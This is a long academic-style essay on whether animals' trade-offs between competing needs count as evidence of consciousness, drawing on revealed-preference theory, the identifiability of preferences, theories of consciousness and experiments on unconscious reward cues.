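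Afriat's method assigns two numbers to each observation. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains that they can be interpreted as the chooser's utility and the marginal utility of income, which for a rat would be the value of one more lever press. The numbers are not unique, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that many utility functions may fit the same finite data.

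A rat with a strict priority for food also passes the test. It would take 10 pellets on day 1 and 5 on day 2, which creates no cycle. The function 3f + w fits these choices, as would any weight on food above 2. Debreu's proof that a lexical order has no utility function concerns quantities that vary continuously. Dean proves in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* that a utility function always exists when the options can be counted off one by one, as they can in any experiment. More generally, Dziewulski and colleagues explain that Afriat's theorem covers every chooser for whom some slightly different basket is always better. This includes a food-first rat, which would always prefer an extra crumb.

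No utility function that always increases with food and water fits Rat 1's choices, so Rat 1 might seem to be a counterexample to the critic's argument. *Revealed Rationality* describes an index that equals 1 for consistent choices and falls as violations waste a larger share of the budget. Rat 1 scores 0.8, because on each day it could have obtained the basket it chose on the other day with only 80% of its presses.

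But Rat 1 may have been thirsty on day 1 and hungry on day 2. If we count a pellet eaten when thirsty and a pellet eaten when hungry as different goods, the rat chose from different baskets on the two days, and the cycle disappears. GARP also assumes that the animal prefers more to less. Without an assumption like this, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a function that gives every basket the same utility fits any data. Choices can therefore violate a fixed utility function only after we have decided what the goods are and that the animal wants them.

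### A utility of 1 for whatever the animal did

If we split goods finely enough, each situation has its own set of options. We can then define

U(a, x) = 1 if the animal does a in situation x, and 0 otherwise.

Every animal, including Sherrington's spinal dogs, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the animal does and 0 to everything else. When an experimenter irritates a dog's shoulder, scratching has a utility of 1. When the experimenter also stimulates its foot, pulling the foot away has a utility of 1 and scratching has 0. The dog's behaviour maximises utility even though its spinal cord doesn't evaluate anything.

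This construction makes the critic's conclusion true but uninformative. It can describe every possible behaviour as fixed weighting, so it would fit a hungry animal equally well if the animal's weights were fixed, if they changed, or if it had no weights. The fit is therefore not evidence that the weights are fixed.

### How finely may we describe the options?

Philosophers have disputed the same move in arguments about rational choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or values. In one of his examples, a person would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The third option reverses the person's preference between the other two, as a decoy does, but for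 a good reason, because it reveals something about the host.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines attempts to remove such inconsistencies by describing the options more finely. For example, tea from a host who offers only tea could count as a different option from tea from a host who also offers cocaine. The larger menu then no longer contains the smaller one, so no rule about adding options to a menu applies. Baccelli and Mongin call this success logically trivial, because the redescribed options satisfy the rule without testing it. The psychologist Amos Tversky had warned in 1975 that a theory becomes empty if we can always reinterpret the outcomes to fit it.

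The philosopher John Broome illustrated this problem with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018) analyses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. If we count that as a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, his preferences no longer form a cycle. But if we allow this, anyone could excuse any cycle in the same way, and the requirement that preferences be consistent would exclude nothing.

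Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If we apply this to animals, the critic is partly right. Food may save a starving animal's life and do nothing for a full one, so we could reasonably count food in the two states as different goods. The effect of hunger, which researchers study more often than decoy effects as a sign of sentience, would then be compatible with fixed weights and would not count as flexibility. A decoy that carries no information and does not affect what the animal gets would not justify counting the options as different when it is present, so a true decoy effect like the slime mould's would still count as flexibility.

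James Dreier objected that someone may not have the preference that would make their choices rational. He would ask Maurice whether he really cares about what he is turning down. A bee cannot answer such a question, and an experimenter cannot infer the answer from its choices. To find out whether a bee prefers a feeder with a decoy nearby to the same feeder without one, the experimenter would have to offer both at once, but then the decoy would be present for both.

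### Goals cannot be separated from the way an animal pursues them

So far we have assumed that the animal chooses what is best by its own standards. Without that assumption, we can infer even less from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for AI systems meant to learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so such a system has to infer both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them.

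Armstrong and Mindermann represent the goals by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill and biases. If π is the complete list of what the person would do in each situation, the observer has to find p and R such that

p(R) = π.

Any reward function whatever can satisfy this equation, because p could be a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour perfectly but do not explain it:

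- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Reversing both the goals and the planner also turns any sensible explanation of behavior into an absurd one that fits equally well. A bee that likes sugar, dislikes heat and chooses well will behave exactly like a bee that dislikes sugar, likes heat and always makes the worst possible choice.

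More observations would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If hunger makes an animal accept more heat for the same sugar, food may have become more valuable to it (a change in R), or it may be overlooking heat that it dislikes as much as ever (a change in p). Only the change in R changes the animal's goals, but both can produce the same choices.

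### Limiting the inputs in advance

The simplest reply to the critic is to settle the inputs before the experiment. If sugar and heat are the only inputs, the critic cannot use the formula that includes hunger, n, and a change in the switching point between well-fed and hungry animals refutes fixed weighting. For theories of rational choice under risk, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly suggests keeping the simple rule and constraining the utility function.

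However, somebody has to choose the inputs, and a different choice can be just as reasonable. Suppose an animal's energy is d units below its ideal level, and its discomfort is d². Eating one unit of food relieves

d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1

units of discomfort. That is 9 units when d is 5 and 19 when d is 10, so the hungrier animal should bear about twice as much heat for the same food. If the inputs are food and heat, the exchange rate has changed. If the inputs are discomfort from hunger and discomfort from heat, it hasn't, because the animal always trades one unit of the first for one unit of the second. A biologist interested in what the body needs has good reason to choose the second description. Limiting the inputs therefore makes flexibility testable, but only relative to those inputs.

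### Preferring the shorter description

We could also prefer the shorter description. Suppose an animal, either well fed or hungry, chooses between two feeders, each with one of four sugar concentrations and one of four temperatures. There are 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 possible situations. A table that assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the animal did needs an entry for each situation, whereas the formula (1 + n)s − 1.5h needs only a few symbols. If the formula fits the choices, it is a much better summary of them.

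This is a good reason to reject the table, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. We can construct their degenerate solutions without a table by taking the shortest program that produces the behaviour and assigning a reward of 1 to whatever it does. Any other solution must also contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. Describing the bee as wanting the opposite and always choosing badly adds only two minus signs to the original description.

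The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible account could be the shortest in a sufficiently odd language, and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. They also argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and mistakes will be longer than the degenerate ones, but this argument relies on the complexity of human biases and may not hold for a worm.

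The length of the formula also can't distinguish fixed weights from state-dependent ones, because "hunger doubles the weight on sugar" and "the value of a feeder is a fixed function of sugar, heat and hunger" describe the same formula.

### Predicting choices not yet tested

A table of utilities written after an animal has acted can fit every choice and still predict nothing, because it has no entry for a situation until the animal has acted in it. A rule with weights, however, applies to new situations too.

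Suppose we have tested a hungry animal only with a feeder that is 10 degrees too hot, and it prefers this feeder to a comfortable one with 20% sugar whenever the hot feeder holds more than 27.5%. Hunger may have doubled the weight the animal gives to sugar, or it may have made any hot feeder worth 7.5 percentage points of sugar more than it would be to a well-fed animal. Both rules fit the data. We can distinguish them by raising the feeder's temperature to 20 degrees too hot, where the animal should switch at 35% sugar under the first rule and at 42.5% under the second.

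This is the best argument for testing animals with new costs and new combinations of costs. But a successful prediction supports the formula whatever we call it. If the animal switches at 35%, the critic can say that it has fixed weights and that hunger is one of the inputs. Even if we could predict every choice the animal would ever make, we could not tell from the choices alone whether hunger had changed its goals or how it pursued them.

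### Treating weights as internal states

The remaining reply is that a weight is something inside the animal. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a similar view about people. Mentalists regard preferences as real states that help cause choices and that we detect indirectly, as physicists detect electrons, while behaviourists regard them as a way of summarising choices. Dietrich and List point out that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. An archaeologist digs up pots and pans to learn how a society lived, and an economist can study choices to learn about preferences.

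If weights are real, two theories that predict the same choices can still differ, and other evidence may decide between them. Dietrich and List mention physiological evidence and people's own reports, but only physiological evidence is available for bees.

An experimenter could also try to change a weight directly. Suppose a drug halves the weight that a well-fed animal gives to heat, from 1.5 to 0.75. The animal should then switch to a feeder that is 10 degrees too hot once it offers 27.5% sugar instead of 35%, and to one that is 20 degrees too hot once it offers 35% instead of 50%. Its choices between two comfortable feeders should stay the same. If the animal instead stored a separate response for each situation, changing any single quantity should not shift all these choices by the right amounts.

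In sea slugs, raising serotonin made full animals bite at weak food stimuli again, and in a separate experiment it made some turn towards a deterrent. One internal change therefore affected more than one decision, as a change in a weight would. This is only partial evidence, because serotonin acts in many parts of the nervous system and the researchers did not test whether several exchange rates shifted together.

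Even a successful experiment would not show whether the drug had lowered a weight or filtered the heat signal, as in the courting fly. To find out, the experimenter would also have to test how the animal responds to heat when no food is involved.

Dietrich and List also rely on the general principle that we should accept the existence of whatever our best theory of a subject requires. Economists mostly agree on theories that include preferences, but biologists have no comparable agreement about bees or slugs, and some explain the same behaviour by inhibition between reflexes. Dietrich and List deliberately leave aside whether the states they defend as real are conscious, and showing that an animal has real weights would not show that it feels anything.

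### Two claims of flexibility

When researchers call a trade-off flexible, they could therefore mean either of two things. One is that the exchange rate between particular goods changes with the animal's state or surroundings. This claim depends on how the goods are described, so someone who describes them differently can deny it without disputing the data. For example, hunger might change the rate at which bees trade sugar for heat but not the rate at which they trade relief from hunger for heat.

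The other claim is that the animal has a mechanism that represents several goods and costs, weights them and compares them when it acts. Redescribing the animal's behavior cannot make this claim true or false. The spinal cords of Sherrington's dogs had no such mechanism, whatever utility function fits the dogs' scratching. Theories about how experience arises in a brain need a claim of this kind, because an animal's mechanisms don't depend on which goods an observer decides to count.

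Behaviour is only indirect evidence about mechanisms. A rat that correctly refuses a combination of two obstacles it has only met separately provides better evidence of weighing than a rat that tolerates more cold when hungry, because gating could also produce the greater tolerance.

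## What theories of consciousness say about weighing competing goals

A theory of consciousness can support using trade-offs as evidence of consciousness if it implies that conscious animals will weigh their goals, or that animals without consciousness cannot. The first claim makes trade-offs more likely in conscious animals, but only the second makes them less likely in other animals. Most theories are clearer about conscious animals than about animals without consciousness.

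### Making information available to the whole brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that all these systems can use. In 2001 Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache described how networks of neurons could form such a workspace. Their version connects perception, memory and movement with systems that evaluate things as good or bad.

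Suppose an animal has ten specialised systems for different needs and dangers. If they could influence one another only through direct links, evolution or learning would have to supply a useful link for each of the 45 pairs. With a workspace, only ten links are needed, one from each system. Two systems can then affect the same decision the first time they favour different actions. The theory therefore gives most reason to test animals with new combinations of needs and dangers. Dehaene and Naccache likewise argued that people need consciousness to combine mental operations in a new way.

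Workspace theory gives less support to the other marks of flexibility. Hunger and danger can affect a decision once information about them enters the workspace, but gating could produce the same effects without a workspace. The theory also doesn't imply graded balancing. Dehaene and his colleagues think information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, so gradually increasing cold might have no influence on a deliberate choice until the animal suddenly became conscious of it. And since the workspace holds little at a time, an animal might consider cold and sugar in turn instead of together.

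In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of scientific theories, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) find that global workspace theory emphasises agency but does not clearly make it necessary for consciousness. They also note that Dehaene and Naccache present the theory as an account of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling action. Applying it to felt pain requires a further argument that information available in this way is also felt.

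### Joining needs, targets and actions

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes the role of consciousness as "integration for action". An animal has to decide what to pursue, how to move and which need to satisfy. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* explains that in Merker's "selection triangle", the choice of action can depend on the target, and the ranking of needs can influence both. An animal could make each decision separately, but according to Closer to Truth's *Merker's Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, it saves effort only if the three decisions constrain one another.

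Suppose drinking is worth 6 to a rat and eating 5, and each metre it has to run subtracts 1. If food is one metre away and water three, eating has a net value of 4 and drinking 3, so the rat should eat. If the distances are swapped, drinking has a net value of 5 and eating 2, so it should drink. A rat that ranked its needs before considering distance would go to the water both times.

Merker's theory therefore predicts that an animal's choices depend on its internal state and its circumstances, which conflicts with any fixed order of needs. The theory is compatible with fixed weights, since the rat in the example chooses by a simple sum. It doesn't cover drawbacks that are new to the animal, or whether choices shift gradually.

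Merker locates this integration between the hypothalamus, which helps regulate feeding, defence, sex and other motivated behaviour, and the superior colliculus, which combines the spatial senses and helps select targets. Macaques with damage to the colliculus can still turn their eyes to a target, but they make fewer kinds of orienting movement and are hard to distract. Merker suggests that their selection of targets has become narrower and less sophisticated. The result fits the theory, since an animal that is hard to distract might look as if it had a fixed priority. However, it concerns where monkeys look, not how they weigh one need against another.

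*Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls Merker's proposal a minority view, because most researchers think the upper brainstem makes consciousness possible without producing it directly. Collerton and Perry (2007) object that his definition is so broad that almost every organism with a brain would count as conscious. If they are right, we would seldom need evidence of a trade-off to call an animal conscious under Merker's theory, because having a brain would nearly be enough.

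Insects are a disputed case. Merker contrasts them with vertebrates, because an ant without a brain can still perform many complex movements if something stimulates its body. But *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains that Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extend his theory to insects. They argue that a region called the central complex does the same job as the superior colliculus, by modelling the moving animal in its environment. On their view, a bee's choice between heat and sugar would matter most if the bee used that model to make it.

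### Conflicts over voluntary movement

Merker (2013) also traces consciousness to the control of action, and credits the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella with work on which contents become conscious. Morsella argued in 2005 that brain systems with different functions need consciousness to influence one another when they compete for control of the skeletal muscles, which we can move at will. A swimmer holding her breath feels the urge to breathe, and someone carrying a hot dish feels the urge to drop it. But we do not notice opposing signals to widen and narrow the pupil, which skeletal muscles do not control.

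This theory gives a reason to look for conflicts over movement, but it doesn't specify how an animal should settle them. The swimmer would feel the urge to breathe even if she always surfaced after exactly 60 seconds, whatever she was diving for. The outcome of a felt conflict might reflect the animal's needs and surroundings, since the competing systems influence each other, but the same system could also prevail every time.

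Sherrington's spinal dogs complicate any simple version of the theory, because their conflicting reflexes also use skeletal muscles. Morsella limits his claim to large response systems with broad concerns, such as avoiding injury or getting food, so he can exclude spinal reflexes. But to apply the theory to a crab or a bee, we would have to know which of the animal's systems qualify. If we could tell only by finding out whether their conflicts are conscious, we could not use those conflicts as evidence of consciousness.

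### Feelings that give goals their value

Dickinson and Balleine try to explain how a goal gets its value. In their account, hunger can directly drive a rat's simple responses, but the rat also knows what its actions produce. The part of the mind that uses this knowledge has no direct access to the body's needs. It learns what a food is worth from how pleasant the food is when the rat eats it. This would explain why rats need incentive learning before hunger changes how hard they work for a food.

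In 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague tested the same idea with illness. Rats that have been ill after eating a food may keep working for it until they taste it again and find it unpleasant. When the rats in this experiment tasted the food again while on an anti-nausea drug, the earlier illness had less effect on how much they worked for it.

The proposal therefore predicts a delay. A rat that learned about hot and cool feeders while well fed should keep its old exchange rate when it gets hungry, and change it only after feeding while hungry. If its choices change as soon as it gets hungry, some other mechanism is responsible, such as gating. A delayed change is thus better evidence for the proposal than an immediate one, even though researchers usually regard quick responses as more flexible.

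New unpleasant outcomes should follow a similar pattern. An animal cannot value such an outcome properly before feeling it, but after one experience it should become less willing to take every action it knows will lead to that outcome.

The drug experiment supports the claim that a nausea-related signal sets the value of food, but it does not show that rats feel the signal. An unconscious signal could change a stored value just as well, so Dickinson and Balleine need a separate reason to think the value must come from a feeling.

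### Weighing needs as part of a larger package

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka approach consciousness through learning. They look for one ability that would show that a lineage of animals has become conscious, and propose unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five features. The animal can learn about

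- patterns made of several features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes,
- stimuli that had no earlier significance for it,
- chains of associations, in which one learned signal comes to predict another,
- events separated by a gap in time,
- changes in value, so that it adapts quickly when a reward becomes worse.

They argue that an animal could evolve all this only if it had eight "hallmarks" of consciousness, which together are sufficient for consciousness in living things. One hallmark is a flexible value system, which revalues stimuli and weighs different needs against each other. Its behavioural signs include decisions in situations of conflict. Birch and colleagues therefore predict that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives will evaluate options according to context and make adaptive motivational trade-offs.

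Birch and colleagues claim that eight hallmarks are together enough for consciousness. An animal with all eight should also make trade-offs, but a trade-off is a sign of only one hallmark, so it doesn't establish that the animal is conscious. Birch and colleagues do not claim that any hallmark is necessary, so an animal that failed to make trade-offs could still be conscious.

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that nematodes and gastropods, the group that includes sea slugs, lack unlimited associative learning. Yet the nematode *C. elegans* and the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* both make trade-offs. If the conjecture is right, neither animal needs unlimited associative learning to do so. Birch and colleagues call the conjecture very tentative, since few people have looked for the more demanding kinds of learning in these animals, and pond snails, which are gastropods, can learn simple chains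 of tastes.

The framework gives indirect support for testing animals with new costs. *Consciousness*, a later paper on the framework, lists educated guesses in new conditions and context-dependent reassessment of value among the functions of this kind of learning. But animals usually need some experience to learn about a previously neutral stimulus, whereas their response to a new cost is most informative before they have had any practice.

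The framework is also less independent of the other theories than it appears. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* explains that Ginsburg and Jablonka compiled their list to reflect a consensus and took elements from global workspace theory. Birch and colleagues cite Morsella for the weighing of needs. Treating Morsella's theory and this framework as two reasons to look for trade-offs would therefore partly count the same reason twice.

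### Can an animal add up its needs?

Cabanac's theory makes the most definite predictions. He holds that pleasures and displeasures add up like positive and negative numbers, so a rat should cross a cold tunnel if crossing it subtracts 3 points and the food at the other end adds 5.

Cabanac (1991) describes a test of this idea in which people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h while the researchers varied its slope from 0 to 24% and the room's temperature from 25 °C down to 5 °C. The walkers rated the temperature and the exercise separately. In other sessions, the researchers set either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. The walkers chose a cool room when the slope was steep and a lukewarm one when the treadmill was level. They chose combinations for which the sum of the two ratings was most favourable.

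But walking uphill warms the body, so slope and temperature are not independent needs. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes a later experiment that avoided most of this problem. People rated how much they enjoyed a video game and then played it in a room that the researchers slowly cooled. Cabanac says they stopped as soon as the displeasure of the cold outweighed the pleasure of the game. He concludes that pleasure makes every decision possible, but two or three pairs of sensations are far too few to establish that.

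In this theory, one point of pleasure always offsets one point of displeasure, but the exchange rate between goods varies. Cabanac coined the word "alliesthesia" for how the same stimulus can feel pleasant or unpleasant depending on the body's condition. Warmth is pleasant to someone who is chilled and unpleasant to someone who is overheated. If hunger doubles the pleasure of sugar, an animal will bear more heat for the same amount of sugar, as it would under state-dependent weighting.

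However, while the animal's state stays the same, its exchange rates must be consistent with one another. Suppose small changes in food, heat and water each have a constant worth. If a rat will bear 2 degrees of heat for one unit of food, and treats one unit of food as equal to three sips of water, it should also bear 2 degrees for three sips. If it would bear only 1 degree, no single scale fits all three comparisons. A rat could pass this test, and so have consistent values, without feeling anything.

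The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that needs cannot be combined into a single total because they differ in kind. No amount of eating, for example, makes up for a lack of water. The brain therefore has to give one need priority, and that need is the one we feel. The priority depends on the situation, so fear can displace sleepiness when an intruder appears. In his view, feelings let an animal choose what to do when its automatic responses do not cover the situation.

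*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* cites Derek Denton's similar view that "primordial emotions", such as hunger, thirst and pain, take over the whole stream of consciousness.

The two views predict different choices when one option also slightly satisfies a second need. Suppose a very hungry and mildly thirsty rat can have either 10 units of food, or 9 units of food and three sips of water. If each unit of food is worth 1 point and each sip 0.5, a rat that adds up its pleasures gets 10 points from the first option and 10.5 from the second, so it takes the second. A rat that gives hunger priority and ignores thirst for the moment takes the first. As thirst grows, the rat that adds should prefer the second option more strongly, while the other rat should switch abruptly when thirst takes priority.

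Balasko and Cabanac's experiment is some evidence that competing motivations are added together, since sweetness and temperature both affected how much their thirsty rats drank. Solms could reply that the rats' priorities changed during the session. If cold replaced thirst as the priority a little later in a warmer tunnel, the total amount drunk would still change smoothly with temperature. To rule this out, researchers would need to record when each rat drank and when it stopped.

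Solms's argument against a total works best against a simple sum of needs. Let h be an animal's hunger and t its thirst. If the animal only tries to keep h + t low, it will be as satisfied with h = 0 and t = 10 as with h = 5 and t = 5, although it may be dying of thirst in the first case. But if discomfort grows with the square of each need, the totals are

0² + 10² = 100 and 5² + 5² = 50,

and the animal will look for water. A common currency can therefore protect each need separately, provided that a neglected need becomes more and more unpleasant. That fits Cabanac's view that pleasure depends on the body's condition.

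The two views can also be combined. Brown and Birch suggest that an animal might compare its feelings in a common currency while those feelings partly suppress one another, which would distort the comparison. They cite evidence that people in pain give too much weight to ending it, even compared with other pains they may suffer later. Such an animal would make graded trade-offs when its needs were mild and act more as Solms predicts when one became intense.

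### The argument from central integration

Butlin and colleagues give the most explicit argument for connecting consciousness with changing needs. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent's goals can be flexible because it learns new goals, or because its preferences change with its needs.
2. Sensitivity to changing needs "may require" a centralised architecture that integrates several sources of information about value.
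3. It would also mean that the agent has to compare the importance of different goals.
4. Conscious pleasure and displeasure "could" provide a common currency for these comparisons.
5. So flexible response to competing goals is "arguably" the most compelling form of flexibility.

The contrast in the first step matters because even very simple agents can usually learn new goals or form habits, as Butlin and colleagues note. For example, an animal that hears a tone before each meal may come to value the tone. Butlin and colleagues think there are better arguments for connecting consciousness with sensitivity to needs.

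They hedge the second, fourth and fifth steps, and present the common currency as a suggestion from other writers, including Cabanac. They state the third step without a hedge, but it isn't true of every response to a changing need. Comparison is necessary only when goals conflict, and decerebrate rats swallow more sucrose when hungry without facing any conflict. The conclusion refers to competing goals, but the argument starts from an animal whose preferences change with its bodily condition, and an animal can have competing goals or changing preferences without having both.

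The nematode's small, hunger-sensitive circuit also makes the second step doubtful. If this circuit counted as integrating information centrally, central integration would be too common to tell us much about consciousness.

Even if an animal needs a single scale, the scale does not have to consist of feelings. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, finds that researchers in several fields have proposed very different common currencies, including biological fitness. If Solms is right that needs cannot be summed, the animal may compare them without any currency. The fourth step therefore depends on Cabanac being right, which is still disputed.

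### Theories that make no prediction

Several leading theories give no reason to look for trade-offs. Recurrent processing theory explains conscious perception by signals that loop back within sensory systems, and doesn't cover how an animal chooses between food and safety. According to attention schema theory, the brain models its own attention, and the content of this model determines what we experience. Such a model could help an animal anticipate distraction from an important task, but the theory doesn't specify how the animal decides which task is important.

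Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical organisation of a system. Butlin and colleagues leave it out of their survey because, on the standard reading, a system could run the same algorithm as a human brain and still lack consciousness if its components were of the wrong kind. On that reading, no pattern of choices could settle whether an animal is conscious. "Integration" is also a technical term in this theory and does not mean weighing several needs in one decision.

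Perceptual reality monitoring, a higher-order theory, is more relevant to competing goals. It holds that a perception is conscious when the brain has classified it as a reliable signal rather than noise, and that the result must feed into a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. Butlin and colleagues compare this with goal-directed action. An animal with such a system could respond when its needs or surroundings change, or when an action has new drawbacks, but the theory concerns whether the animal's beliefs are reliable, not how it weighs its goals.

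The table compares the theories with the four marks. "Entailed" means that any system the theory describes must have the mark, or that its authors explicitly predict it. "Suggested" means that the mark fits the theory but follows from it only with a further assumption. No entry means that an animal with the mark must be conscious. "Context" means the animal's circumstances, not the presence of decoys. Cabanac's theory would rule out decoy effects unless the decoy changed how pleasant the other options were.

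| Theory | Graded balancing | Internal state | New costs | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | absent | suggested | suggested | suggested |
| Merker's midbrain theory | absent | entailed | absent | entailed |
| Morsella's theory | absent | suggested | absent | suggested |
| Dickinson and Balleine's proposal | absent | entailed, after experience in the new state | suggested, after one experience of the cost | absent |
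| Unlimited associative learning | suggested | entailed | suggested | entailed |
| Cabanac's common currency | entailed | entailed | entailed, if the cost feels unpleasant | suggested |
| Solms's theory | absent | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | absent | suggested | suggested | suggested |
| Recurrent processing | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Attention schema | absent | absent | absent | absent |
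| Integrated information | absent | absent | absent | absent |

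## Whether trade-offs need conscious processing

If weighing one goal against another depends on consciousness, people should do it worse when they are unaware of one of the goals. Brown and Birch think it is unclear whether anyone has investigated this. Most human research on unconscious processing concerns vision, and researchers have no reliable way to make people unaware of a pleasure or pain without changing its influence on their behaviour. Some researchers doubt that unconscious pleasures and pains are even possible. In the closest experiments, researchers hide the size of a reward from people and measure how hard they work for it.

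### Working for money nobody saw

In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007), 18 people squeezed a handgrip for money. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound or a penny appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds between two "mask" images, which make a brief picture hard to see. The harder people squeezed, the more of the coin's value they kept. They almost never reported seeing the coin at the two shorter durations, though they almost always saw it at 100 milliseconds. They squeezed harder for the pound at all three durations. At 50 milliseconds, the pound also produced a stronger skin response, a sign of arousal, and more activity in a region at the base of the forebrain.

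Awareness of the coins changed abruptly between display times of 50 and 100 milliseconds, while the coins' effects on force and on skin and brain responses grew gradually with display time. A person's response to a reward can therefore increase gradually while they remain unaware of the reward's size, so graded balancing seems to be a poor sign of awareness.

Mason and Lavery review related experiments. Ziauddeen and colleagues found that people also responded more forcefully to unseen cues for high-value foods than for low-value ones. In another experiment, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. The morphine experiment comes closer to showing an unfelt pleasure, because participants did not notice the reward itself, whereas the other experiments hid only a picture of it.

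People may work harder for a larger reward because they are trading off effort against money, or because the reward signal just energises their muscles. To distinguish the two, an experimenter also has to vary the cost or the chance of success.

### Combining reward with other information

In an experiment published in 2009, Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts varied a task's difficulty by asking people to remember either three or five digits for a reward of 1 cent or 50 cents. The coin appeared for 300 milliseconds, which made it visible, or for 17 milliseconds between masks. The researchers measured mental effort by how much people's pupils widened. The 50-cent coin increased effort only when people had five digits to remember, whether or not they had seen the coin. This is sensible, because extra effort on an easy task is wasted. The same researchers found a similar pattern when people had to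 tap a key 25 times in either 3.5 or 10 seconds.

A follow-up experiment suggests that people were not weighing reward against difficulty when the coin was unseen. They tapped for money with one hand while the other either squeezed a handgrip hard or held it loosely. Squeezing earned nothing, so it should not have changed how much people were willing to tap for a given coin. When people saw the coin, squeezing hard made no difference. When they did not see it, the more valuable coin had a greater effect on tapping when they squeezed hard than when they held the grip loosely. Exertion seems to have made people more responsive to the unseen reward, which is a form of gating.

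Zedelius, Veling and Aarts instead varied the chance of success by telling people, before each coin appeared, whether they would be able to win it. A sensible person should work in proportion to the coin's value multiplied by the chance of winning it, which here was either 0 or 1. People who saw the coin did something like this, since a valuable coin improved their memory only when they could win it. When people did not see the coin, a valuable one improved their memory even if they could not win it, as if only its value counted.

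These results are the best evidence that awareness helps people make trade-offs. However, a picture shown for 300 milliseconds also gives the brain much more information than one shown for 17, and a weak signal might reach fewer parts of the brain for reasons unrelated to consciousness. A better experiment would use identical displays that people sometimes see and sometimes miss, and compare the trials where they saw the display with those where they missed it.

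### Speed against accuracy

People who work faster usually make more mistakes, so they have to balance speed against accuracy. In *Unconscious reward cues increase invested effort, but do not change speed–accuracy tradeoffs* (2010), Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts used arithmetic problems to test whether an unseen reward can change this balance. The reward shrank as time passed, and a wrong answer earned nothing. When people saw that a large reward was available, they emphasized accuracy more. Unseen rewards increased effort without changing the balance.

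Zedelius, Veling and colleagues (2012), in *Promising High Monetary Rewards for Future Task Performance Increases*, found a similar difference when people responded to tones. A high reward made them faster whether the reward information was displayed briefly or for longer, but they traded speed against accuracy only with the longer display.

Unseen cues can shift the balance between speed and accuracy if people already know what each cue requires. In *Adjustments of response speed and accuracy to unconscious cues*, Reuss, Kiesel and Kunde (2015) told 24 students that one letter meant "be fast" and another meant "be accurate". The students then moved a pointer to a target and clicked. They were 475 milliseconds faster after a visible "fast" cue than after a visible "accurate" cue, and clicked 18 millimetres further from the target's centre. When the cues were masked so that students didn't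 consciously see them, the differences were 14 milliseconds and 0.5 millimetres, about 3% as large.

Reuss and colleagues suggest that their instructions explain why they found an effect and the 2010 arithmetic experiment did not. Their students had already linked each letter to a way of responding, so the masked letter only had to trigger it. In the 2010 experiment, people had to work out for themselves how a large reward should affect their balance of speed and accuracy. If this explanation is right, an unseen cue can activate a trade-off that has already been prepared but may not be enough to produce a new one.

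### Were people really unaware?

All these results depend on how researchers measure awareness. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* distinguishes subjective measures, which rely on what people report, from objective ones, such as asking them to guess which stimulus appeared. Someone who reports seeing nothing but guesses the right coin 60% of the time is unaware by the subjective measure but arguably aware by the objective one. Researchers have not agreed on which to use.

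How awareness is measured can affect the results. *Effort responses to suboptimal reward cues are related to striatal dopaminergic functioning* again found that people performed better for larger rewards, but participants could identify the briefly shown cues slightly more often than chance. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *No Evidence for Unconscious Reward Priming Effects on Performance*, reproduced the effect with the usual measures of awareness but found none with a more sensitive measure. However, *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements* applied strict controls for awareness and still found that larger unseen rewards increased effort, though less than visible ones did.

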